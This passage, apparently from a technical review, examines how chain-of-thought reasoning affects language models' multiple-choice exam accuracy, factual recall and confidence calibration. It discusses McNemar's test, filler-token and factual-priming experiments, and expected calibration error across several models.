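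Cloze scoring can also understate a model's knowledge. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probability and 50.8% by the answer it wrote, while Mistral 7B scored about the same either way. *My Answer is C* (2024) documents the same mismatch and gives an example where the probabilities favour C but the written answer is A. Models trained to chat often begin with an introductory phrase, in which case the first token is a poor guide to the answer that follows.

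### Small net changes, many changed answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan gave both prompts the same 4,183 questions, so each question falls into one of four groups.

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right directly | 1,511 | 750 |
| Wrong directly | 512 | 1,410 |

Reasoning turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, a net loss of 238 questions, or 5.7 percentage points. Together, these changes affected 1,262 questions, 30% of the total. If they had split evenly, with 631 in each direction, the accuracy difference would have been zero.

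McNemar's test asks whether such a split could be luck. It ignores the questions with the same result under both prompts, because they don't favour either one. If reasoning were neither better nor worse overall, the remaining questions would split about evenly, like coin tosses. The statistic is

$$\frac{(750-512)^2}{750+512} = \frac{238^2}{1262} \approx 45.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and one as high as 45 less than once in a billion times. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result, but the test can't show whether the harm came from the reasoning or from the program that reads the answers.

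The published counts also contain an error. They imply accuracies of 54.1% and 48.4%, but the study reports 47.6% and 41.9%. The gap between the two accuracies is 5.7 points in both cases, so the mistake is probably in the two groups that the test doesn't use.

Bayram's main experiment shows a very different pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 981 questions with their original five options and again with five more options borrowed from other questions. With ten options, it missed 115 questions it had answered correctly with five, and correctly answered 11 it had missed. Only 13% of the results changed, but nearly all went from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by 10.6 points and McNemar's statistic is about 86.

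### How large a difference could be luck?

The 95% margin of error on an accuracy difference is $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of the $n$ questions whose answers change between right and wrong. This is about twice the standard error used earlier for the CLEAR results. The table gives margins in percentage points for three sample sizes from the medical studies.

| Questions | One score near 50% | Difference, if 30% change | Difference, if 10% change |
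|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±5.4 | ±3.1 |
| 1,200 | ±2.8 | ±3.1 | ±1.8 |
| 4,183 | ±1.5 | ±1.7 | ±1.0 |

Guo and colleagues tested open models on 1,200 questions and the others on 400. Three of the ten gains on MedMCQA and three of the seven on the JAMA cases were under one point, well within any of these margins. Llama 3.1 70B's loss of 3.1 points on the JAMA cases is about equal to the margin if 30% of its answers changed. Qwen 2.5 72B's loss of 6.5 points on MedQA exceeds the margin, as do GPT-5.2 Chat's losses of 10 points or more. MedGemma's loss of 5.7 points is more than three times the margin for 4,183 questions. GPT-4o's gain of 1.7 points on the same questions is borderline if 30% of its answers changed but clearly exceeds the margin if 10% did, which is probably the better assumption for a stronger model.

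A 95% margin also misses the true value about one time in twenty. Guo and colleagues compared the two prompts 51 times with three wrong options, so two or three differences would probably fall outside the margin even if reasoning had no effect. Sprague and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by their 182 comparisons, which lowered it to 0.027%.

### Option order and random sampling

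A model that tends to choose A scores higher on a test where A is often the right answer. On MedMCQA, always answering A scores seven points higher than random guessing. Reasoning can strengthen or weaken this tendency, and it seems to have strengthened MedGemma's.

Small models can strongly favor certain answer letters. In Bayram's test, the accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B ranged from 17.4% to 56.1% depending on which of ten letters was right, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged only from 79.4% to 85.1%. Each letter was the right answer to a different set of questions, so some of the variation may come from difficulty.

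Sadanandan and Behzadan report a much larger effect of option order, but the result is doubtful. When they shuffled or rotated the options, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 47.6% to between 20.2% and 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the same model averaged 45.1% in a separate test on 1,000 questions, each asked with the options in four different orders. The program may have compared the model's answers to the reordered questions with the original answer key. That would also explain why accuracy stayed at exactly 47.6% when the researchers moved only the wrong options.

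Randomness in the model's output also adds noise. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Sprague and colleagues used temperature 0, but Guo and colleagues used 0.7. Suppose a model that answers directly gives the right letter a probability of 0.6 and a wrong letter 0.4. It always answers correctly at temperature 0, but only about 64% of the time at 0.7. After a chain of thought, the preceding text usually almost determines the final letter, so the randomness enters through the reasoning instead. Sampling may therefore lower accuracy more for direct answers than for chain-of-thought answers, which would make reasoning look more useful than it is. Guo and colleagues ran everything at 0.7, so we can't tell from their results how large this effect is.

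### Unequal computation

A direct answer can be a single token, while a chain of thought may take several hundred. Reasoning may therefore improve on a single direct answer without being the best use of the extra computation. The matched comparison that Sprague and colleagues recommend needs several different direct prompts, because repeating one prompt at temperature 0 would give the same answer every time.

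Sadanandan and Behzadan's test with four option orders is a small example of using extra computation without reasoning. A majority vote over the four direct answers scored 49.0%, about 4 points above the average for a single order. They also describe a vote over several chains of thought, but their results table has no score for it, so we can't compare the two votes.

In Bayram's pilot test on 100 questions, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens with thinking off and 4,096 with it on. Thinking raised accuracy in seven of the ten models that completed both runs, but none of the gains was significant after a correction for ten tests. The average time per question was 2 to 627 times as long with thinking on. Because the token limit was also higher with thinking on, the test can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the higher limit.

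### Faulty and leaked questions

Wrong answer keys usually shrink the measured difference in accuracy between two prompts. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have wrong keys, and reasoning adds 4 percentage points on the other questions and nothing on these. The measured gain is then 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points. The gain shrinks further if reasoning finds the true answer more often on the questions with wrong keys, because those answers are marked as mistakes.

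A question can also have more than one right answer. In Bayram's experiment, GPT-6 Astra lost 115 answers, 102 of them to borrowed options. It lost 24.4 points on questions that seemed to ask for an exception, such as which item does not belong to a category, and 5.9 on the others. A borrowed option from outside the category is also a correct answer to such a question. In an audit of 200 questions, one reviewer judged that 47 had several right answers, while another found 31 and left 25 undecided. A model that reasons carefully may well choose an option that is defensible but wrong according to the key. Bayram's results don't carry over directly to MMLU-Pro, because experts reviewed its added options.

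Leaked questions are harder to detect. These benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the questions in training. Memorising the answer letters helps most when the model answers directly, which leaves less room for reasoning to improve accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that leakage doesn't threaten their comparison, because a memorised answer should not change with the prompt. But a model might not give the memorised answer after writing several hundred tokens of discussion, which would make reasoning appear harmful. Sprague and colleagues didn't measure leakage either, and tried to limit its influence by testing many models on both older and newer datasets.

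### When a direct prompt doesn't stop the reasoning

Bayram asked GPT-6 Astra for a single letter and no explanation, with its reasoning effort set to low. The model still reported hidden reasoning on 46.1% of the 12,000 questions, and this reasoning made up about three quarters of the tokens it produced. Its overall score of 81.4% is therefore not a direct-answering score. It got 96.2% right when it reported no reasoning and 64.1% when it did. The model decided when to reason and probably did so on the harder questions, so this gap doesn't show that reasoning hurt.

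Sprague and colleagues checked how early the answer appears in the visible text. That was good evidence for models without hidden reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra would pass the same check despite its hidden reasoning. If GPT-5.2 Chat also used hidden reasoning in Guo and colleagues' study, they measured its large losses by comparing one kind of reasoning with another.

Bayram ran four open models with thinking switched off, and they wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 tokens per question, so some models can still truly answer directly.

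### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Let the chains of thought finish, and report how many responses reached the length limit under each prompt.
- Extract the answer in the same way under both prompts. Jo and colleagues' method of adding "Answer:" and reading the option probabilities works for both. Then check a sample by hand.
- Show the result with unreadable answers counted as wrong and again with them left out.
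- Use the same questions for both prompts and publish all four counts, so that others can run McNemar's test.
- Choose the sample size in advance. To detect a two-point difference when 30% of answers change, a test needs about 2,900 questions just to bring the margin of error down to two points.
- Run each question with several option orders, and either use temperature 0 or repeat the whole test.
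- Include a direct baseline that uses about as much computation as the chain of thought, such as a vote over differently worded prompts.
- Record reasoning tokens as well as visible text, and don't call an answer direct if the model reasoned first.
- Prefer questions with checked answer keys, written after the model's training data ends.

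## How can writing out reasoning help or hurt the recall of a fact?

Writing out reasoning can help a model recall a fact that it has stored but can't produce immediately. It does little for facts the model never stored, and a false statement in the reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. The best evidence for these effects comes from questions without answer options, where the gains are much larger than on exams.

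Writing out reasoning can help a model recall a single fact, which is puzzling because such a question has no steps to work through. Nobody can deduce which bassist founded a particular Scottish band. It seems that the model either has the name stored or doesn't, so a paragraph of reasoning should change nothing.

### Stored facts that a model can't state

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish between storing a fact and recalling it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of the group Friends Again. They wrote ten questions about each fact and asked each of 13 models every question eight times.

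Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. The model receives the Wikipedia text until just before the answer, then either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. The fact is easiest to reproduce here because the prompt resembles the text the model saw in training. Four more questions test recall without that text. Two ask for the bassist, whose name comes after the band's in the Wikipedia text, and two "reverse" questions give the bassist and ask for the band. The last four repeat these four questions as multiple choice, with four options each.

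For each question $q$, let $c_q$ be the number of right answers and $i_q$ the number of wrong ones, leaving out the few that the grader could not classify. The question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues always measure encoding without reasoning, so that the model can't deduce the fact from other facts.

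They measure knowledge with and without what they call thinking. For the Gemini and GPT-5 families, which are reasoning models, they turn the built-in reasoning on or off. For GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3 models, they use a chain-of-thought prompt instead. The table covers seven of the 13 models and gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column. That column takes only the encoded facts a model could not recall directly and gives the percentage it recalled with thinking.

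| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded, never recalled | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |
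| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 11% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode nearly all the facts but can't directly recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. With thinking, those shares fall to 11% and 12%. Most of the strongest models' errors are therefore failures to recall a fact they have encoded. Small models also make errors because they never encoded the fact. Gemma 3 4B fails to encode more than half of the facts, and a chain of thought can't recover those.

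Recall failures look larger here than they would on an ordinary test because a model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes all four recall questions, two direct and two reverse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%.

The column for facts recalled only with thinking also counts gains without subtracting losses. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that models fail to recall some facts after thinking that they can recall directly, but those facts stay in the "recalled directly" column. Gemini 3 Pro's 14.9 points therefore overstate its net gain, by an amount they don't report, and differ from the exam accuracy differences, which subtract the answers that reasoning makes wrong.

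### Is it recall, inference or luck?

Thinking could raise these scores in three ways, and Calderon and colleagues work out what each would predict.

A model that thinks first may give more varied answers. If it names the wrong club eight times out of eight when asked where Oasis played their first concert, it might name the right one twice after varied chains of thought. That raises the chance of at least one right answer, but more variety can't make a model consistently right. Calderon and colleagues list six reasoning models that did become more consistent. With thinking, there were more questions that these models would answer correctly nearly every time, so variety alone can't explain their gains.

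Alternatively, the model might infer the answer from other facts. Oasis came from Manchester, and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that put on new bands, so the Boardwalk is a good guess. This inference doesn't require the model to have encoded the fact itself, so if thinking worked this way, it should also help with facts that the model hasn't encoded. But the reasoning models recovered at most about 20% of those facts, compared with 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly.

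The remaining explanation is recall, in which thinking helps the model retrieve a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues prefer this explanation, partly because each fact needs only one step. They admit that their evidence doesn't fully exclude inference, since a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the neighbouring facts from which it might infer it. The facts that a strong model hasn't encoded are also likely to be the most obscure, so they would be hard to recover by any method.

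Recall is hardest when a question differs from the text the model learned from. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 tests, but the rarity of the fact and the direction of the question did. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

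For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, but the model had also missed more of the rare facts without thinking. Thinking recovered about 55% of the rare facts it had missed and 73% of the popular ones, so rare facts were still harder to recover. For GPT-5, thinking added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them.

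### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

The models that reasoned only because of a prompt gained much less. GPT-4.1 recovered about a third of the encoded facts it could not recall directly, and Gemma 3 27B about a fifth. With chain-of-thought prompting, the three larger Gemma models were more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it almost every time, as would be expected if their answers became more varied. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures.

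This matters for chain-of-thought prompting because most of the exam comparisons so far used ordinary models with a prompt. If models learn to find stored facts when developers train them to reason, then "think step by step" can't give that skill to a model without the training. Calderon and colleagues present this evidence as suggestive, because the Gemma models also differ from the reasoning models in size and training data. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after reasoning training.

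### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how reasoning helps models recall facts. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. Each model's stored knowledge is the same in both modes, so it can't explain a difference between them. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions with checked answers, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with names. Neither set is multiple choice.

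Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model answers a question $n$ times and $c$ of the answers are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all questions. When $k$ is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. Suppose that 2 of 100 answers to some question are right. Then pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. With a large $k$, the measure shows whether the model can reach the answer at all, even if it rarely does.

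Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The gain was often larger at large $k$ than at $k = 1$, and Qwen3 32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified nearly doubled at some values of $k$. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets models produce answers that are practically out of reach without it.

High pass@k values don't necessarily show better recall, because a model can also raise them by guessing more widely. Many factual questions ask for a year, and a model that tries a dozen plausible years will eventually hit the right one. Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models also become more consistent is stronger evidence of better recall, though of Gekhman and colleagues' three models, Calderon and colleagues report it only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A person who asks a question once gets only the pass@1 benefit. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, turning reasoning on raised accuracy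 from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions.

The gains did not come from breaking complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one fact, and the gains were no larger on the few labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. That subset is small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

### Filler text that raises accuracy

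In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

Meaningless filler tokens may act as a computational buffer. A model runs its whole network once for every token, and each run can use the intermediate results of the earlier ones. A model that answers at once has only the runs over the question. Filler tokens add more runs before the model answers, which it may use to refine its answer.

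Another possible explanation is that the model works better in reasoning mode, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. To check, Gekhman and colleagues also tried the phrase "Let me think." only once. This did worse than the long filler, so the length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased up to about 2,000 tokens of filler but shrank steadily from about 4,000 to 16,000.

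One question was about the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search it could not run, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single phrase. This case is only an illustration, because the two answers are one year apart and a small random change could have the same effect.

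The filler seems to account for more of the gain in ordinary accuracy than Gekhman and colleagues' emphasis suggests. They report elsewhere that the model's accuracy with normal reasoning was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Measured against those figures, filler alone produced about three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and almost nine tenths on EntityQuestions, though these shares are rough because they combine two analyses. The researchers base their view that recalled facts drive most of the benefit on pass@k over many samples.

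Gekhman and colleagues also note that early studies found no benefit from filler text in models without reasoning training. This is another reason to doubt that the effect occurs in ordinary models given a chain-of-thought prompt.

### Facts that lead to other facts

The reasoning on these questions consisted mostly of candidate answers, search plans and related facts, and rarely contained logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts helped the model recall the answer, much as thinking of a band's other members can help a person remember its drummer. They call this factual priming.

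To test it, they used a language model to extract the facts from each chain of thought. They removed statements that only repeated the question, or that gave away the right answer or the model's final answer. Then they gave the remaining list to the model and asked the question again, once with reasoning off and once with the list in place of the reasoning. For comparison, they ran the same tests with meaningless text of similar length.

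The facts worked clearly better than the meaningless text in both modes. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full reasoning with the short list worked just as well and used far less text. The gain therefore doesn't depend only on extra computation.

Gekhman and colleagues asked a model, "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" With reasoning off, the model answered Jitari Malla, which is wrong. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and gave the right answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then took the facts from that list, removed the one that named the tenth king, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off, and it answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king.

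The example has two weaknesses. First, a question about the tenth king requires counting as well as recall, and listing the first nine kings does the counting. Second, the model then only has to continue a familiar sequence, as it would when completing a text from its training data. The list resembles the Wikipedia passages that Calderon and colleagues use to test encoding. A chain of thought may help because the model writes out part of the original context.

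The filter may also have left the right name in some lists. Gekhman and colleagues removed a statement only if it linked the answer to the question. They deliberately kept other mentions of the answer, since a model may name it while recalling related facts. Where the name remained, the model had to pick it out, which is easier than producing it from nothing.

### How much of a chain does the model need?

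If related words and facts help recall, the order of the reasoning shouldn't matter much. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* tests this by having one model write a chain of thought, then giving the text, intact or scrambled, to a model that must answer with only a letter. The table shows the main results on 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions.

| Text before the answer | Accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
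|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% | 57% |
| Three-word pieces in random order | 78.3% | 83% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% | 98% |
| Complete chain | 84.2% | 100% |

Three-word fragments in jumbled order kept more than four fifths of the benefit, and sentence order made almost no difference. Deleting sentences such as "the answer is C" changed little, so the second model wasn't just copying a stated conclusion. Wikipedia passages on the same topic, matched for length, gave almost no gain.

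In the main setup, Qwen3.5 35B, the stronger model, wrote the chains, and Qwen2.5 14B answered. The 34-point gain therefore includes knowledge and calculations that the answering model may not have had, so it isn't a measure of recall. A chain can also point to an answer without stating it, for instance by finding fault with the other options.

Three other setups are better evidence about recall because the same model wrote the reasoning and answered the question. In two of them, with Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini, three-word pieces recovered only 35% and 42% of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences on MMLU-Pro, while five-word pieces recovered 81% and 92%. The medical questions of MedQA are a more useful test here because much of MMLU-Pro is calculation. They show the same general pattern, with three-word pieces recovering 63% to 76% of the difference in all three setups.

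These results fit factual priming but not the computational buffer. The Wikipedia passages gave the answering model just as much extra text to process, and it barely improved. However, the two experiments differ in many ways, including that Gemini 2.5 Flash processed the filler in reasoning mode, while the models in this test chose a letter directly. The buffer may work only when a model trained to reason is in reasoning mode.

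### False facts along the way

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can prime itself with false facts as well as true ones. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and had the same model, with access to web search, check each fact in them. They discarded chains that contained no facts or any fact the checker could not verify. They then compared the remaining chains in which every fact was correct with those that contained at least one false fact.

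| | All facts right | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified, right final answers | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions, right final answers | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so chains with a false fact would reach the right answer less often even if the false facts did no harm. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared chains with and without a false fact within each question, using questions with at least ten chains of each kind. They plotted the success rate of the chains with a false fact against that of the chains without one and fitted a line. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference.

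When chains for the same question are compared, those with a false fact are still correct less often than clean chains, but the gap is much smaller. If the fitted line passes near zero, chains with a false fact would be correct about 42% of the time on a question that clean chains answer correctly half the time. In the pooled figures for EntityQuestions, the success rate falls by more than half. Most of that larger gap seems to come from differences in question difficulty.

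Even the smaller gap may be partly a statistical artefact. Each success rate comes from a limited number of chains, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis makes an ordinary fitted line flatter than it should be. Suppose that false facts had no effect, that the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that every question had just ten clean chains. The expected slope would then be

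$$\frac{1/12}{1/12 + (1/6)/10} \approx 0.83,$$

where 1/12 is the variance of the true rates and (1/6)/10 is the average variance from sampling. With 40 clean chains per question, the slope would be about 0.95. Most questions probably had more than ten, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain a good part of it.

A false fact in the chain may cause a wrong answer, or it may only be a sign that the chain started badly. Inserting a false fact into an otherwise good chain and checking whether the answer changes would settle this, but Gekhman and colleagues didn't try it.

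Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a system could gain by avoiding bad reasoning chains. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified would rise from 27.9% to 30.2% if the system kept only chains that mention facts, and to 31.3% if it kept only chains whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, it would rise from 56.9% to 59.8%. This is a simulation and has limited practical use at the moment, because a system that can search the web to check every intermediate fact could search for the answer instead. They see more promise in training models to prefer such chains.

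Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to invent something. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on questions they had to answer from memory. For most of the models, more time to reason did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers, and for GPT-5 mini it increased false answers. Some longer chains contained made-up details that supported the model's prior belief, which made it more confident in a wrong answer.

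This is compatible with the gains that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared reasoning with no reasoning, while the 14-model study compared more reasoning with less. Both results could hold if the first stretch of reasoning recovers most of the facts the model can recall, and further reasoning mainly adds opportunities for error. The filler experiment, where the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens, is consistent with this explanation.

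A chain of thought can hurt even when the facts in it are correct. In the gout example from the medical exams, MedGemma correctly described what both drugs are for in its chain of thought and still chose the wrong one.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

GPT-4o's average gain from chain-of-thought prompting was close to zero on the recall subjects of MMLU, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7 to 11 points from reasoning on open factual questions. One plausible explanation is that multiple-choice exams include the right answer among the options. A student who can't name the drug for acute gout may still recognise colchicine in a list. If models are similar, seeing the options already helps them recall many of the facts that reasoning would help them recall on an open question, so reasoning adds less.

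An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that, out of 100 facts, a model recalls 72 directly, has encoded another 26 but can't recall them directly, and lacks 2. If thinking recovers 15 of the 26, it adds 15 points on open questions. Now suppose the same questions come with four options, and the model recognises the right answer for 21 of the 26 without thinking. Thinking can then help with only the other 5, and if it recovers the same share of them, it adds about 3 points.

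Several findings suggest that models recognise facts more easily than they recall them. Calderon and colleagues found that 12 of 13 models recalled fewer facts on reverse questions than on direct ones. When the questions came with four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. A preference for one letter can't explain this, because the researchers shuffled the options so that each position held the right answer equally often. The models evidently had the link between band and bassist in both directions, but often couldn't produce it in one of them.

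Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, observed the same difference while models were learning. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on them. All the models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The difference remained even though the models reasoned before answering in these tests.

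GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with moderate coverage, the models often could not state the right value but could confirm it and reject a wrong one.

When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer to open questions but recognized both versions as correct. A model could therefore have trouble with a medical exam question that lists both a current treatment and the one it replaced, although they didn't test multiple-choice questions or real medical facts.

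Answer options may explain the small exam gains. This is an inference, because the published results don't include a direct test. Calderon and colleagues ran the multiple-choice questions with and without thinking, but they report accuracies for that format only without thinking. Publishing the remaining accuracies would show whether thinking helps the same models less on the same facts when the options are visible.

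Two other explanations are possible. Exam facts appear in many textbooks, so models may recall them directly, leaving little for thinking to recover. But Gemini 3 Pro gained 11.3 points from thinking even on the most popular Wikipedia facts, so familiarity alone would probably not bring the gain down to zero. GPT-4o may also have gained little because it was prompted to reason without being trained to. But GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model that was also only prompted, recalled a further 10.3% of the Wikipedia facts with thinking. That figure leaves out the facts that thinking made it lose, so it overstates the net gain.

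Both comparisons suggest that the answer options are at least part of the explanation, as do two earlier results. Reasoning helped more on MedMCQA when Guo and colleagues removed the correct option, though a bias towards "None of the Above" may explain some of this. When Lei and colleagues strictly instructed models to give only the answer, accuracy fell much more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

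## Does it make a model's confidence more or less trustworthy?

Chain-of-thought prompting usually makes a model's answer-token probability less trustworthy. Once a model has written out reasoning for an answer, it gives that answer a probability near 1, whether or not the answer is right. Vote share, which requires several chains of thought per question, is more reliable, though it can still be far higher than accuracy. The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. Reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models do, but making them reason for longer can raise their stated confidence in wrong answers, especially on questions that test recall.

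### Seven models on MMLU

In their MMLU tests, Fu and colleagues also recorded the probability each of the seven models gave to the letter it chose. On average, every model gave its chosen letter a higher probability after reasoning. Some of the increase is justified, because accuracy also rose. But confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, and it rose more for the wrong ones.

Part of that difference may arise because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Suppose a model answering directly gives its right answers an average probability of 0.95 and its wrong answers 0.70. After reasoning, the first average can rise by at most 0.05, while the second can rise by as much as 0.30. A larger rise for wrong answers is still harmful, because it shrinks the gap that lets a user tell likely errors from likely correct answers.

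The table gives the ECE for each model, where lower is better. The last two columns cover only the questions where the model chose the same letter under both prompts.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same letter, direct | Same letter, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
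| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, ECE worsened for five of the seven models, although Gemma 2's change was tiny. When a model is overconfident in every group of answers, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident in every group after reasoning, its average confidence rose by at least 17 points more than its accuracy did.

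The ECE of the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, improved overall, probably because reasoning corrected more of their answers than it spoiled, and this outweighed their extra confidence in answers that didn't change. The improvement doesn't mean that they became better judges of their own answers. On questions where a model chose the same letter under both prompts, its accuracy is identical, so only a change in confidence can move the ECE. On those questions, the ECE worsened for all seven models.

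With reasoning, confidence rose in nearly every subject. Confidence in wrong answers rose considerably even in history and moral disputes, where reasoning didn't help accuracy. Global Facts, on which GPT-4o lost five points with reasoning in Hoshino and colleagues' tests, was among the ten subjects where confidence in wrong answers rose most. Reasoning therefore seems to work worst on recall questions, where it adds a lot of confidence but little or no accuracy.

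Fu and colleagues also looked closely at two responses. In the anaphylaxis example, where flawed reasoning ended in the right answer, the model's confidence was about 10 points higher than when it answered directly, though the reasoning gave no grounds for the increase. In the other, the model had to judge two acts, ordering a two-year-old out of the house and spending the grocery money on cannabis. It reasoned fluently that only the second was wrong, and gave that incorrect answer a probability of 94%. Fu and colleagues point out that this is lower than the 99% or more they saw after correct reasoning, so the probability is still somewhat informative. Using it to catch errors would require a very strict threshold, though, and two hand-picked examples can't show how often one would work.

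### Why a single chain looks so certain

After a model has written a chain of thought $r$ for a question $q$, its answer-token probability is $P(a \mid q, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question and that particular chain. The model could have written many other chains, and some of them would have led to other answers. Its overall belief in $a$ is the average over all the chains it might write, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

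$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r).$$

Suppose we sample ten chains for one question. Six end in A and four in B, and each time the model gives its final letter a probability of 0.99. A single chain shows a confidence of 0.99, but the average probability of A over the ten chains is at most (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.01)/10 ≈ 0.60, and the vote share of A is 0.6.

Now suppose that this overall belief is accurate, so that over many questions like this one, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. A single chain ends in A six times out of ten and in B four times out of ten, so its accuracy is

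$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52,$$

while its token confidence is 0.99 every time. The vote picks A, is right 60% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6, which is perfect calibration. Nearly all the doubt in this example lies in which chain the model happens to write, and the answer token comes too late to show it.

Direct answering avoids this problem because the model has not yet written anything that commits it to one answer, so it can spread its probability over several letters. That spread may differ from the average over chains, since reasoning may bring up facts that the model doesn't use when it answers directly.

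Vote share is an imperfect measure of confidence too. With ten chains and a true share of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15, so the observed share could easily be 0.5 or 0.7. Vote share is also high when the model repeats the same misconception in every chain, which is one reason it correlated only moderately with correctness in Hoshino and colleagues' MMLU tests.

### Testing the explanation on models that read images

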